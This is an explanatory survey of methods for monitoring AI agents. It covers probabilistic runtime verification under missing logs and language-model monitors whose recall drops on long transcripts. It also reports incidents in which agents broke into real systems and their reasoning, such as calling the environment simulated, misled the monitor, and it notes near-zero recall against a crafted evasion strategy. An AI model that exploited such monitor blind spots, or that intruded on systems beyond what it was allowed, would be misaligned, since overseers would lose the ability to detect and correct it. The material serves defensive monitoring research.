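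### Whether "unknown" comes up too often

A monitor that is allowed to return "unknown" may do so too often to be useful, but forbidding that answer is not a solution. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues prove that if a violation involves events from at least two sources, and an adversary can suppress records, no monitor can avoid both false alarms and false all-clears, never return "unknown", and always answer by a deadline, all three at once. The proof uses two sessions that look identical to the monitor, only one of which is a violation. For example, the agent may upload a file in both sessions but read credentials first in only one, and the record of that read never arrives from the separate system that logs file access.

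The robot tests partly support the objection. Even with every event report and summary in use, the monitor returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks, although two of the three runs contained a deliberate fault. When the robots sent only every second event report, the monitor returned "unknown" in all 69.

The number of unknowns depends heavily on what the monitor knows about each gap. Suppose the company's log loses one entry in 1,000 at random. With 200 entries per session, about 18% of sessions have a gap, or 1,800 of the 10,000 sessions in a month. If the log doesn't show how many entries are missing, the monitor can't certify any of these sessions. If the entries are numbered, the monitor can see that most of these sessions are missing only one. Breaking the rule takes both a credentials access and an upload, so a session with one missing entry and neither event recorded satisfies the rule.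 If 5% of sessions contain a recorded access or upload, the number of unknowns falls from 1,800 to at most about 260. A crash that loses entries in bulk would leave more unknowns.

A monitor can return "unknown" because of how it calculates, even when the log contains enough information for a definite verdict. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) describe a rule that the last three readings of a processor's load may not add up to more than 15. The first reading is missing but must be between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that updates a running total using ranges adds 7 to a total between 10 and 14, then subtracts a reading between 1 and 5. It gets a result between 12 and 20, so its verdict is "unknown". If the monitor instead calls the missing reading x, the total is x + 9 + 7 −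 x = 16, which is a definite violation. Such formulas can grow with the length of the log, but the researchers show how to keep memory use constant for purely logical rules and for purely linear arithmetic.

Waiting for late records can also help. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) presents a method that updates verdicts as those records fill the gaps. This method is better suited to offline monitoring than to blocking an agent's actions.

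Assumptions about the system let a monitor judge more logs, but a false assumption can make its verdict wrong. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) has the monitor ignore any sequence of events that the assumptions exclude. It adds a fourth verdict, "out of model", for logs that contradict the assumptions. Suppose the company assumes that its network gateway blocks every upload that breaks the rule. The log "read, gap, upload" then satisfies the rule, because the gap must have contained an approval. A complete log with "read, upload" is out of model and shows that the gateway failed. But if the gateway fails while the log has a gap, the monitor wrongly returns "satisfied".

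How much of a problem an "unknown" verdict is depends on how the company uses it. At call 187, it is reason enough to ask a person to approve the upload, which takes a minute. In an offline review of 260 sessions, it doesn't help reviewers decide where to start unless the monitor also estimates probabilities, because a gap that almost certainly hides nothing gets the same verdict as one that probably hides a leak.

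## Estimating risk from noisy records

Ranking the unresolved sessions for review requires probabilities, such as how often agents upload files, how often detectors are wrong and how often records go missing. A monitor can use these figures to maintain a belief, which is the probability of each state the agent might be in, given the records so far. An error in any of the figures carries over into the belief.

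### The forward filter

The usual starting point is a hidden Markov model. It lists the system's possible states, which the monitor can't see directly. It also gives the probability of starting in each state, of moving from any state to any other in one step, and of each state producing each possible record. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and that each record depends only on the state at that step.

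The forward filter updates the belief when a record arrives. Let b(s) be the current belief in state s, P(s, s′) the chance of moving from s to s′, and O(s′, z) the chance that state s′ produces record z.

1. Predict: for each state s′, add up b(s) × P(s, s′) over all states s.
2. Weigh: multiply each result by O(s′, z).
3. Normalise: divide by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose an agent starts out safe, has a 1% chance of turning unsafe at each step, and stays unsafe once it does. A detector raises an alarm in 80% of unsafe steps and 5% of safe ones. Before the first record, the estimated chance that the agent is unsafe is 1%. If the first record is an alarm, the weights are 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for "unsafe" and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for "safe", so the estimate rises to 0.008/0.0575, or 13.9%. Adding the chance that the agent turns unsafe at the next step raises the estimate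 to 14.8%. A second alarm then raises it to 73.5%, while no alarm lowers it to 3.5%.

The filter stores only the latest belief, so the work per record doesn't grow with the length of the session. Its estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance that a session becomes unsafe at each step. A 1% chance per step would make 87% of 200-step sessions unsafe. At the company in the invented example, 0.2% of sessions contain a violation, which implies a chance of about 0.001% per step. At that rate, two alarms in a row at the start of a session raise the belief to only 0.3%, and four raise it to 41%.

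### When a gap is evidence

Suppose the first record is an alarm and the second is missing. If records go missing equally often in safe and unsafe steps, the missing record doesn't change the weights, and the belief stays at the predicted 14.8%. If they go missing in 30% of unsafe steps and 5% of safe ones, a missing record is six times as likely in an unsafe step, and the monitor should weigh it like any other record.

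| Second record | Belief in "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Alarm | 73.5% |
| No alarm | 3.5% |
| Missing at random | 14.8% |
| Missing, with losses in 30% of unsafe and 5% of safe steps | 51% |

The 51% applies if the logging fault began after the first step. If the fault could also have removed the first record, that record's survival is weak evidence that the agent was safe. This evidence lowers the belief to 10.6% after the alarm and 44% after the gap.

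Medical researchers face the same problem. *State dependent missingness in hidden Markov models* notes that a drug can look better than it is if the patients who react badly to it drop out of the trial. In simulations in *Ignorable and non-ignorable missing data in hidden Markov models* (Speekenbrink and Visser, 2021), letting the rate of missing data differ between states reduced bias when the rates did differ, and did not reduce accuracy when data were missing at random. But when the rate changed over time and not with the state, a model that let it vary only by state gave biased estimates. A log that loses more records as a session gets longer could cause this error, since the monitor might mistake the growing number of gaps for growing danger.

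A gap in the records can stop being useful evidence once its cause is known. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025) deals with activity trackers, which record nothing when people take them off. It explains that treating data as missing at random usually depends on having other information about why they are missing. If large outputs crash a company's logging software and a separate record shows the size of each output, the monitor can compare gaps with other steps of the same size, and stop treating a gap as a sign of danger if size explains the losses.

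A company could estimate the loss rates by comparing its log with an independent record, such as an operating system trace, over a set of sessions it has already classified as safe or unsafe. Unsafe sessions are scarce, so the rate for unsafe steps will be uncertain. If that rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the belief after the gap could range from 14.8% to 51%.

### Filling in the gaps in a software log

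Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, brought the forward filter into runtime verification. Monitoring slows programs down, so they wanted to switch it off part of the time and still estimate the probability that a run had obeyed a rule. Their filter tracks pairs of states, one from the program and one from the automaton that checks the rule. While monitoring is on, each event moves the automaton in the usual way. During a gap, the filter uses the hidden Markov model to calculate the probability of each possible event, and divides the probability among the automaton's possible states accordingly. If the log doesn't show how many events are missing, the filter averages over the possible lengths of the gap.

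Suppose the upload rule is applied to the log "read, gap, upload", where entry numbers show that one event is missing. Suppose also that the event after a credentials read is an approval 30% of the time, an upload 1% of the time and something irrelevant otherwise. Just before the recorded upload, the session therefore has a 30% chance of being clear, a 69% chance of being restricted and a 1% chance of being already violated. If agents upload something in 40% of steps that follow an approval and only 2% of other steps, the recorded upload makes it much more likely that the missing event was an approval. The weights are 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for a permitted upload and 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for a violation, so the chance of a violation is about 10%. If agents uploaded equally often with and without approval, that chance would be 70%, although the logical verdict is "unknown" in both cases.

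Even rough estimates could save reviewers a lot of work. The filter might give 250 of the company's 260 unresolved sessions a 0.1% chance of a violation and the other 10 a 20% chance. If these estimates were right, reviewers who read only those 10 sessions would find, on average, 2 of the 2.25 expected violations.

Stoller and colleagues tested their filter on simulated logs from a Mars rover mission. The rule required every command to succeed without first being reported as a failure. They generated 200 traces, about half of which broke the rule. They learned the model's probabilities from 100 of the traces and replaced 47% of the events in the other 100 with gaps. They then grouped these test traces by estimated probability of compliance and compared each group's average estimate with the share that had complied. The average difference was 2 percentage points, versus 31 points when they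 checked the surviving events as if nothing were missing.

This test was easier than a real deployment would be. The researchers used the original traces to tell the filter which command each missing event belonged to, and the same simulator produced the training and test data. The score also depends on being right on average, so a monitor that gave every trace a 50% chance of compliance would have scored well too, despite being useless for deciding which traces to read.

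The original algorithm was also slow. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) reports that estimating states often added more than ten times as much overhead as monitoring the events themselves. It describes two faster versions. One calculates the updates in advance and stores them in a table, which is fast but can take a lot of memory and requires knowing beforehand what kinds of gap may occur. The other, a particle filter, approximates the belief with many simulated copies of the program. It moves each copy at random according to the model, then resamples the copies, favouring those that fit the latest event. Using more copies makes the belief more accurate but takes more computation, and a log with many gaps needs more copies because they spread out.

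Bartocci and Grosu also recommend a low-overhead check of part of the program's state when a gap ends. An agent monitor could do the same after a logging failure by checking which files exist and which network connections are open. This would narrow down what happened during the gap, though it wouldn't recover the missing entries. A monitor can also use its belief to decide where to look more closely. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues describe a method for this, Adaptive Runtime Verification, on a project page titled *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*. The method uses the estimated risk of a violation in the near future to determine which parts of a program to monitor more closely.

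### Choices with unknown probabilities

A hidden Markov model needs a probability for everything that can happen, but some events have no known probability. A company may be able to measure how often its logging software fails, but not how often users will make a particular request next month. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) presents a monitor for systems with both kinds of event. Its example is an aircraft coming in to land while a vehicle moves near the runway. The errors of the aircraft's camera have known probabilities, but the driver's choices do not.

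A Markov decision process represents such a system by allowing several possible actions in each state, each with its own probabilities for the next state. A scheduler is any rule that settles all these choices. Every state s also has a risk r(s), such as the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps. The risk after a sequence of records τ is

R(τ) = max over schedulers σ of Σ Pr_σ(π | τ) × r(last state of π)

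where the sum covers all the paths π that the system could have taken. For one scheduler, the sum is the average risk of the current state, weighted by the belief. The maximum then selects the scheduler that makes this average highest, so the true risk cannot be higher if the model is correct.

In the earlier example, suppose the chance of turning unsafe is 1% at a step where the agent reads the company's own files and 5% at a step where it reads text from the internet. The monitor has no information about which kind of step the agent is on or how common each kind is. If risk is the probability of being unsafe, the worst-case risk is 45.7% after one alarm and 93.8% after two, compared with 13.9% and 73.5% when every step carries a 1% chance. A monitor that intervenes at 40% would act on the first alarm, even though a safe session of 200 steps contains about ten false alarms.

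Filtering is much harder when a system has both probabilities and unknown choices. If it has only unknown choices, the monitor can track a set of possible states, as the monitors for incomplete logs do, and if it has only probabilities, the monitor can track a single belief. With both, each scheduler leads to a different belief, so the monitor has to track a set of beliefs. Because the risk is a weighted average, its maximum always occurs at an extreme point of this set, and the monitor can drop any belief that is a mixture of others. The number of extreme points can still grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues construct systems with 2n + 1 states in which the system is equally likely to be in any of n pairs of states, and unknown choices determine which state in each pair it would occupy. This gives 2ⁿ beliefs, or more than a billion for a system with 61 states.

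A monitor can't safely drop beliefs that seem harmless, because later records can turn any of them into the worst case. It also can't safely round small probabilities down to zero. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor that ignores a state with a probability of one quarter then assigns zero probability to the next record. The error of such a monitor has no general limit.

The polynomial-time alternative avoids listing beliefs. It makes one copy of the model for each record received and links the copies in order. Any path that doesn't match a record returns to the start, which in effect discards it and tries again. After the last record, a path goes to a "bad" end with probability equal to the risk of its current state, and to a "good" end otherwise. The maximum probability of reaching the bad end equals R(τ), and standard optimisation methods can calculate it in time polynomial in the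 size of the model and the length of the log. However, the monitor must keep all the records, so memory use grows with the session.

Filtering is still competitive on some systems. Junges and colleagues gave each method one second per update on 50 random traces. On an airport model with 20,910 states, both methods finished every trace, but when the researchers gave the sensor an additional hidden state, filtering finished none. On a much smaller model of two robots avoiding each other, with 2,161 states, filtering finished 1 of the 50 traces at the full length of 500 records, and the alternative finished 49. Filtering slows down because of the number of states that remain possible after a given set of records, not the size of the model, and a poor log of an agent's actions leaves many states possible.

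### Learning a cautious monitor

Both methods assume that a correct model is already available. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn one from simulated runs. They define the ideal monitor as the one whose risk estimates have the smallest average squared error, given what it can observe. Even this monitor can be wrong, because its observations may leave out something important. A monitor is cautious if its estimate is never below the ideal monitor's. A monitor that always put the risk at 100% would meet that definition, so the aim is to be cautious while staying as close to the ideal as possible.

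The model replaces each transition probability with a range, such as 1% to 5%, and the monitor uses the values in these ranges that give the highest risk. If the true probabilities all lie within the ranges, the monitor is certain to be cautious. The ranges start out almost as wide as possible and narrow as data come in. To avoid wasting simulations on common situations, the software calculates the lowest and highest risk for a sample of traces and runs more simulations of the situations where the two are far apart. The ranges would converge on the true values with unlimited data if the model has the right list of states, but a range based on limited data may miss the true value.

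The researchers compared this monitor with one that used a single learned estimate for each probability. On a model of two robots, the single-estimate monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, usually slightly, while the monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference was larger in a system designed to contain situations that very rarely occur in training. There, the single-estimate monitor sometimes rated high-risk traces as low-risk because its training data included so few examples of those situations.

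The results were worse when the researchers withheld part of the system's state in a snakes-and-ladders game. Even the monitor with ranges then underestimated the risk of some traces, because ranges protect against wrong probabilities but not against a missing state. On the largest models, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's. The researchers suspect that violations were too rare in the data and that learning stopped too early. The method also requires a simulator that reveals the true states during training, and ordinary agent logs don't include those states.

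### ProbGuard

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, ProbGuard, that uses a learned model to predict an AI agent's violations so that it can intervene before they happen. An engineer first chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave the stove on unattended, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs and converts the counts into probabilities. In the stove example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on, robot in the kitchen", or 16.8%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every move that the engineer hasn't ruled out, so that a move missing from the recorded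 runs doesn't get a probability of zero.

ProbGuard uses this model to calculate, for each state, the probability that the agent will stay safe from then on. It intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold, either by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its instructions. The researchers tested it in simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

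| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but the agent then completed few tasks. Warning the agent instead preserved most of its usefulness and still prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes. A warning works only if the agent cooperates, so these results provide little evidence about an agent that would ignore one.

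The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard warned before every violation at every threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on a set of safe drives, but in three of the seven test scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, and in one only 0.01 seconds before, leaving little time to act. A threshold of 0.7 gave up to 38.7 seconds' warning but flagged all the safe drives, and a threshold of 0.5 flagged 75% of them.

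ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 runs. The researchers calculate that, for the household agent, a formal guarantee that its estimates are within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. That guarantee would cover errors in the learned probabilities but not errors caused by a poor choice of states.

ProbGuard uses an ordinary Markov chain, which treats the state as known. At each step it reads the facts, identifies the state and looks up the probability of staying safe. If a faulty sensor reports that the stove is off when it is on, ProbGuard looks up the wrong state. One remedy is to average the probability of staying safe over the forward filter's belief about the state. Suppose the chance of staying safe is 99% with the stove off and 70% with it on, and the records make "off" 60% likely. Looking up the likelier state gives 99%, so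 a monitor that intervenes below 90% would do nothing. The average is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 70% = 87.4%, so the monitor should intervene.

### Detectors that fail together

The forward filter also assumes that a detector's errors at different steps are independent. If the same harmless file set off both alarms in the earlier example, the belief should stay at about 14.8% instead of rising to 73.5%.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest possible probability of a violation without assuming that errors are independent. In its example, an agent redacts sensitive data from one file, combines the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The outgoing file is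 sensitive if the second file is, or if the first file is and the redaction fails.

If these events were independent, the first file would leak with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total risk would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, so the first file leaks with probability 10%. This leak also never coincides with a sensitive second file, so the two probabilities add up to 30%. A monitor that blocks at a risk of 30% would stop the agent only if it used the worst-case estimate.

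Assuming that failures are independent can greatly understate the risk. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice, and each run has a 10% chance of failing, this assumption gives a 1% chance that both fail. But a tool that misses a certain kind of data will probably miss it again, so the true chance could be as high as 10%.

Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each added event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each event and each pair of events. This allows some combinations of probabilities that could never occur, so the result can be too high but never too low. In tests on two sets of recorded agent runs, the calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

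On the first set, with a limit of 20%, their method blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, while a simulation that assumed independence blocked 60% of them. The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random and counted a run as a violation if its worst-case risk exceeded the limit, so these figures show how well each method approximates the worst case, not how many real leaks it would prevent. In practice, a company would have to measure the error rates, and the bound would hold only if attackers couldn't raise them.

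Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. In another test, the researchers specified that sensitive files tended to occur together, which lowers the chance that at least one file is sensitive. At the 20% limit, only 61% of the runs blocked by the simulation that assumed independence exceeded the limit, compared with 98% of those blocked by the researchers' method, which could account for the correlation.

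Long sessions weaken the worst-case bound. If an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of containing sensitive data that the detector missed, the chance that the result contains some is 1% if the errors always occur together and 63% if they are independent. In the worst case, no two errors coincide, and the chance is 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can rise to 100% even when each risk is tiny. A monitor that relied on the bound would then block everything, unless the company knew enough about the correlations to rule out the worst case.

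### Whether an agent fits a small Markov model

All the models above are small compared with a language model. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a language model's text generation as an equivalent Markov chain with a finite number of states. But each state is a whole stretch of text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts just 1,000 fragments long. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) likewise treats an agent's state as its entire interaction history. No monitor could estimate transition probabilities for such states, because almost none would ever occur twice.

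One way to get a small model of an agent's behavior is to take away the agent's memory. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model only a description of the current state at each decision, then builds the resulting Markov chain and checks it exactly. This shows that the calculation is feasible, but a coding agent relies on its history, and removing that history would make it a different system.

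Evidence suggests that what happened earlier in a run or conversation affects later behaviour. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) fitted two-state chains to conversations with language models and found that a behaviour was generally more likely in a turn if it had appeared in the previous turn. According to *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026), estimates of reliability can mislead if they treat clustered failures as independent. A small Markov model can represent this kind of persistence, so these findings are stronger evidence against treating steps as independent than against using Markov models. An agent that reacts at call 187 to something it read at call 41 is harder to represent, because the Markov model's state must include a record of what happened at call 41.

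The three states of the upload rule contain everything needed to check it, however complicated the agent is. Predicting what the agent will do next is harder. A "restricted" agent that is running tests may be much less likely to upload a file than one that has just failed and is looking for help, but a model with a single "restricted" state averages the two probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues list this as a threat to the validity of their results.

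Filling in a short gap doesn't require as accurate a model as predicting the rest of a session. Stoller and colleagues consider a fairly inaccurate model good enough for gaps, because the surrounding records correct many of its errors. A forecast of the next 100 steps has no later records to correct it, so small errors in the transition probabilities can build up.

A company can test whether a given model is good enough. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to the traces of language-model agents and checks the fit, but leaves validation on raw trajectories from two widely used agent test sets, SWE-bench and τ-bench, to future work. A company with some complete transcripts could delete records from them in the pattern that its logging faults produce, run the filter and compare its estimates with what happened. It could also check whether using the previous state as well as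 the current one improves predictions of the next. If so, the model's states leave out something relevant. The company would need to repeat both tests whenever it changed the underlying language model, because the old transition probabilities describe an agent that it no longer uses.

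## How transcript length and missing context affect AI monitors

A language model can monitor an agent without a list of states or any transition probabilities. It reads the transcript as text, so it could in principle connect an upload at call 187 with a file opened at call 41. But a model that receives the whole transcript doesn't necessarily use all of it.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model with a prompt that tells it what to look for. The monitor reads the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results, then writes out its reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Scores worked much better than yes-or-no answers when false alarms had to be rare, probably because a company can raise the threshold for review until its reviewers can keep up. When the model refused to answer or gave no valid score,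 the researchers recorded a 5, so an unscored session looks the same as one the monitor found moderately suspicious.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that language models became less reliable as their input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying out a series of repeated words. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers rarely test monitors on transcripts above 100,000 tokens, so most published recall figures describe short sessions.

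### Harmful actions in long transcripts

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) measured how monitors perform on longer transcripts. To test obvious violations, they edited one command in a real, harmless coding session. To test subtle ones, they took short transcripts from an existing test set, MonitorBench, and added harmless sessions either before the violation or on both sides of it. Three leading models of spring 2026 served as monitors: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models received instructions similar to those of Anthropic's own offline monitor and answered only true or false.

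After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the models missed subtle violations 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These multiples depend heavily on each model's original miss rate. The model with the 30-fold increase must have missed at most one in 30 subtle violations originally, because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%. Obvious violations also became harder to find, and no model caught all of them in the longer transcripts.

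The position of the violation mattered as well as the length of the transcript, and monitors did worst when the violation was in the middle. When a subtle violation had 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it, recall fell to 5% for a model that answered without reasoning first. Recall fell much less for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

The experiment's main weakness is its measurement of false alarms. Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they didn't measure the rate precisely. A model with a rate of 1.9% has an unfair advantage over one with a rate of 0.1%, so comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between lengths for the same model. The additional misses could also mean either that the monitor became worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones or that it became less likely to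 flag long transcripts in general. A lower threshold would fix the second problem, but true-or-false answers have no threshold to lower. The effect of position suggests that a general drop in flagging isn't the whole explanation, because it should affect violations equally wherever they are in the transcript.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives results for the company's first-stage monitor, which reads transcripts before any later filtering. An early version answered immediately, while its replacement reasons before answering.

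| Test | Answers immediately | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on hard MonitorBench cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |
| Recall on Anthropic's internal test set with 200,000 before | 81% | 87% |
| Internal test set with 400,000 before | 77% | 87% |
| Share of ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

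The MonitorBench figures come from only 20 cases, each read three times. Repeated readings average out some of the randomness in the model's answers but don't add new kinds of violation. If a monitor catches 13 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 41% to 85%. The fall in recall from about 90% to about 65% is better established than either figure, because the same cases appear at both lengths. Added text hurt performance much less on the internal test set, which suggests that the effect of length depends on how conspicuous the violations are.

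Anthropic notes that the case with harmless text on both sides is less like its actual use of the monitor, which it runs many times during a session. An action in the middle of the finished transcript was therefore once near the end, where the monitor was more likely to detect it. The 5% and 32% figures are more relevant to a company that checks each transcript only once, after the session.

These tests don't cover an agent that knows the monitor's weaknesses. The monitor's recall was about zero against the best strategy that one human tester devised.

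### When harmless runs look suspicious

Long transcripts can also produce the opposite error. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families as monitors of an agent that made payments for a user. The monitors scored each run from 1 to 5. The researchers paired every harmful run with a matching run without the violation, and extended both to various lengths, some over 50,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless runs shrank to about zero in the longest runs. In some tests beyond 30,000 tokens, harmless runs scored higher than harmful ones.

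Yang and colleagues suggest that a model that can't keep track of events in a long run defaults to treating the run as suspicious. Martin and Roger's monitors tended to miss violations instead. Those monitors were told to give a balanced judgment and not to flag certain legitimate activities, which may be part of the reason. A monitor that has lost track of the details may err in whichever direction its prompt encourages. The lengths at which monitors failed also differ greatly between the two studies, so neither gives a general limit. In the payment runs, the added text also changed the mix of tool calls, so short and long runs differed in more than length.

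One remedy is to have a model read the whole run and, under neutral instructions, write a ledger of the relevant facts, such as which payments the user authorised and which the agent made. A second model then scores the run from this ledger alone. With this method, the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless runs rose to more than 1.5 points for most types of violation in runs of more than 50,000 tokens.

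Part of this gain may come from more specific instructions rather than from splitting the work. The researchers wrote separate extraction instructions for each of the four types of violation, but told the ordinary monitor only to look for concerning behaviour. Xu's monitors also became much more accurate when given one sentence on what to check. A company that doesn't know which violation to expect would need several ledgers or a much broader one.

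Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to judge at least 80% of runs involving one kind of financial violation, apparently because it mistook the review for a request to help commit the offence. It stopped refusing under the neutral instructions, which asked it only to extract facts. But the resulting ledger was sometimes so neutral that the second model failed to recognise the violation and gave it a low score.

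### Reasoning, actions or everything

Even for a short transcript, a developer has to decide which parts to show the monitor. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can reveal a harmful intention before any action does, but it can also contain excuses.

Anthropic uses two offline monitors. One reads only the agent's latest output, including its reasoning, and the other also reads everything before it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a later company report, both were still in use in July, though the second had moved to a newer model, Opus 4.8.

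In Anthropic's April tests, the latest-output monitor flagged 96% of a set of harmful conversations from the agent's reasoning alone, and 97% when the reasoning no longer discussed the harmful goal directly. Its recall on single outputs written for the test was only 72%, but a conversation gives it several chances. If its errors were independent, three outputs with 72% recall each would give a 98% chance of at least one alarm.

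A monitor with this view would probably miss the leak in the invented session. In its latest output, at call 187, the agent proposes to upload an archive of debugging results. The agent hasn't noticed that the archive contains a password, so its reasoning doesn't mention one, and the credentials file appears only in the text from call 41. High recall on agents that deliberately pursue a harmful goal is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch accidents.

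*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* compares monitors that read an agent's actions, its reasoning, both, or passages that another model selected. In seven of eight combinations of monitor and test environment, monitors did better with some partial view than with all the reasoning and actions. The runs were no longer than about 40,000 tokens, so extreme length can't explain this. Agents often described their harmful task so openly that the monitor concluded the user had requested it, even though the monitor could also see the user's real instructions. Monitors that read only actions, however, did worst in five of the eight combinations and never did best.

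Anthropic found both effects when it examined how its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, it reported how its offline monitor would have handled three of these incidents. In the one involving Claude Mythos 5, the agent's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In April, an earlier version of the monitor had flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, so with the reasoning included, the monitor's results for a serious incident apparently differed little from those for a normal session.

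The reasoning had the opposite effect in an incident involving an unreleased research model. The monitor would have flagged that session, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and described it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic suggests the transcript may not contain enough information to establish that any harm occurred. Commands sent to a practice server can look the same as commands sent to a stranger's server, and a monitor needs an outside record to tell them apart. In the third incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack.

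A company could have the monitor read each session both with and without the reasoning, and send the session for review if either reading raised an alarm. That would have flagged all three incidents. But the combined false alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the two separate rates. Legitimate security exercises may also look alarming without the explanations.

### Why reading less can help

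The Mythos 5 result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which implies that an ideal monitor never gains from losing information. The inequality applies to the best possible monitor for each view. Anthropic tested one model with one prompt, and that monitor did worse with the full transcript than an ideal monitor would.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a limit on how far a real monitor can fall short. They consider a monitor that reads an agent's request and reasoning and predicts whether the final output will have some property, such as cheating on a test. For such a monitor,

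accuracy of the ideal monitor − accuracy of the real monitor ≤ √(2ε)

where ε is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the ideal monitor puts the chance of a violation at 55% in every session, and the real one puts it at 45%. Then ε is about 0.02, and the formula allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 10 points, because the ideal monitor calls every session a violation and is right 55% of the time, while the real monitor calls none a violation and is right 45% of the time.

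Anwar and colleagues show that ε is at most the sum of two errors. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the agent's output from its reasoning, and the elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges an output even when given the output. Using the agent's own model as the monitor would remove the information gap but wouldn't correct bad judgment. For current models, the researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger problem, and they cite cases where misleading explanations distracted monitors. The Mythos 5 case fits this description. The agent's reasoning was all readable, but the monitor accepted a false claim in it despite evidence in the same transcript.

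### More checks and more reasoning

The simplest way to keep a monitor from missing an action in a long transcript is to check the session repeatedly as it grows. Martin and Roger tried this by cutting transcripts off after successive actions and giving the monitor everything up to each cutoff. More frequent checks helped because the monitor could read a harmful action while it was still near the end of the transcript.

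Checking a fraction of the calls may be enough. In April, Anthropic's full-context monitor checked about 25% of the calls in which agents running on its most common software took an action. If a company checked a random quarter of the calls in the invented session, there would be a 98% chance of at least one check between the upload at call 187 and the end at call 200. But frequent checks also create more chances for false alarms. A 200-call session would have about 50 checks, and if each independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless sessions would trigger at least one. The true share would be lower because successive checks cover almost the same text and tend to repeat the same mistakes, but the false alarm rate per session can still be much higher than the rate per check.

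Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder after every tool call to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped monitors find obvious violations but not subtle ones with 300,000 tokens of harmless text on each side. A reminder can direct a model's attention to an action, but the model still has to recognise that the action is harmful.

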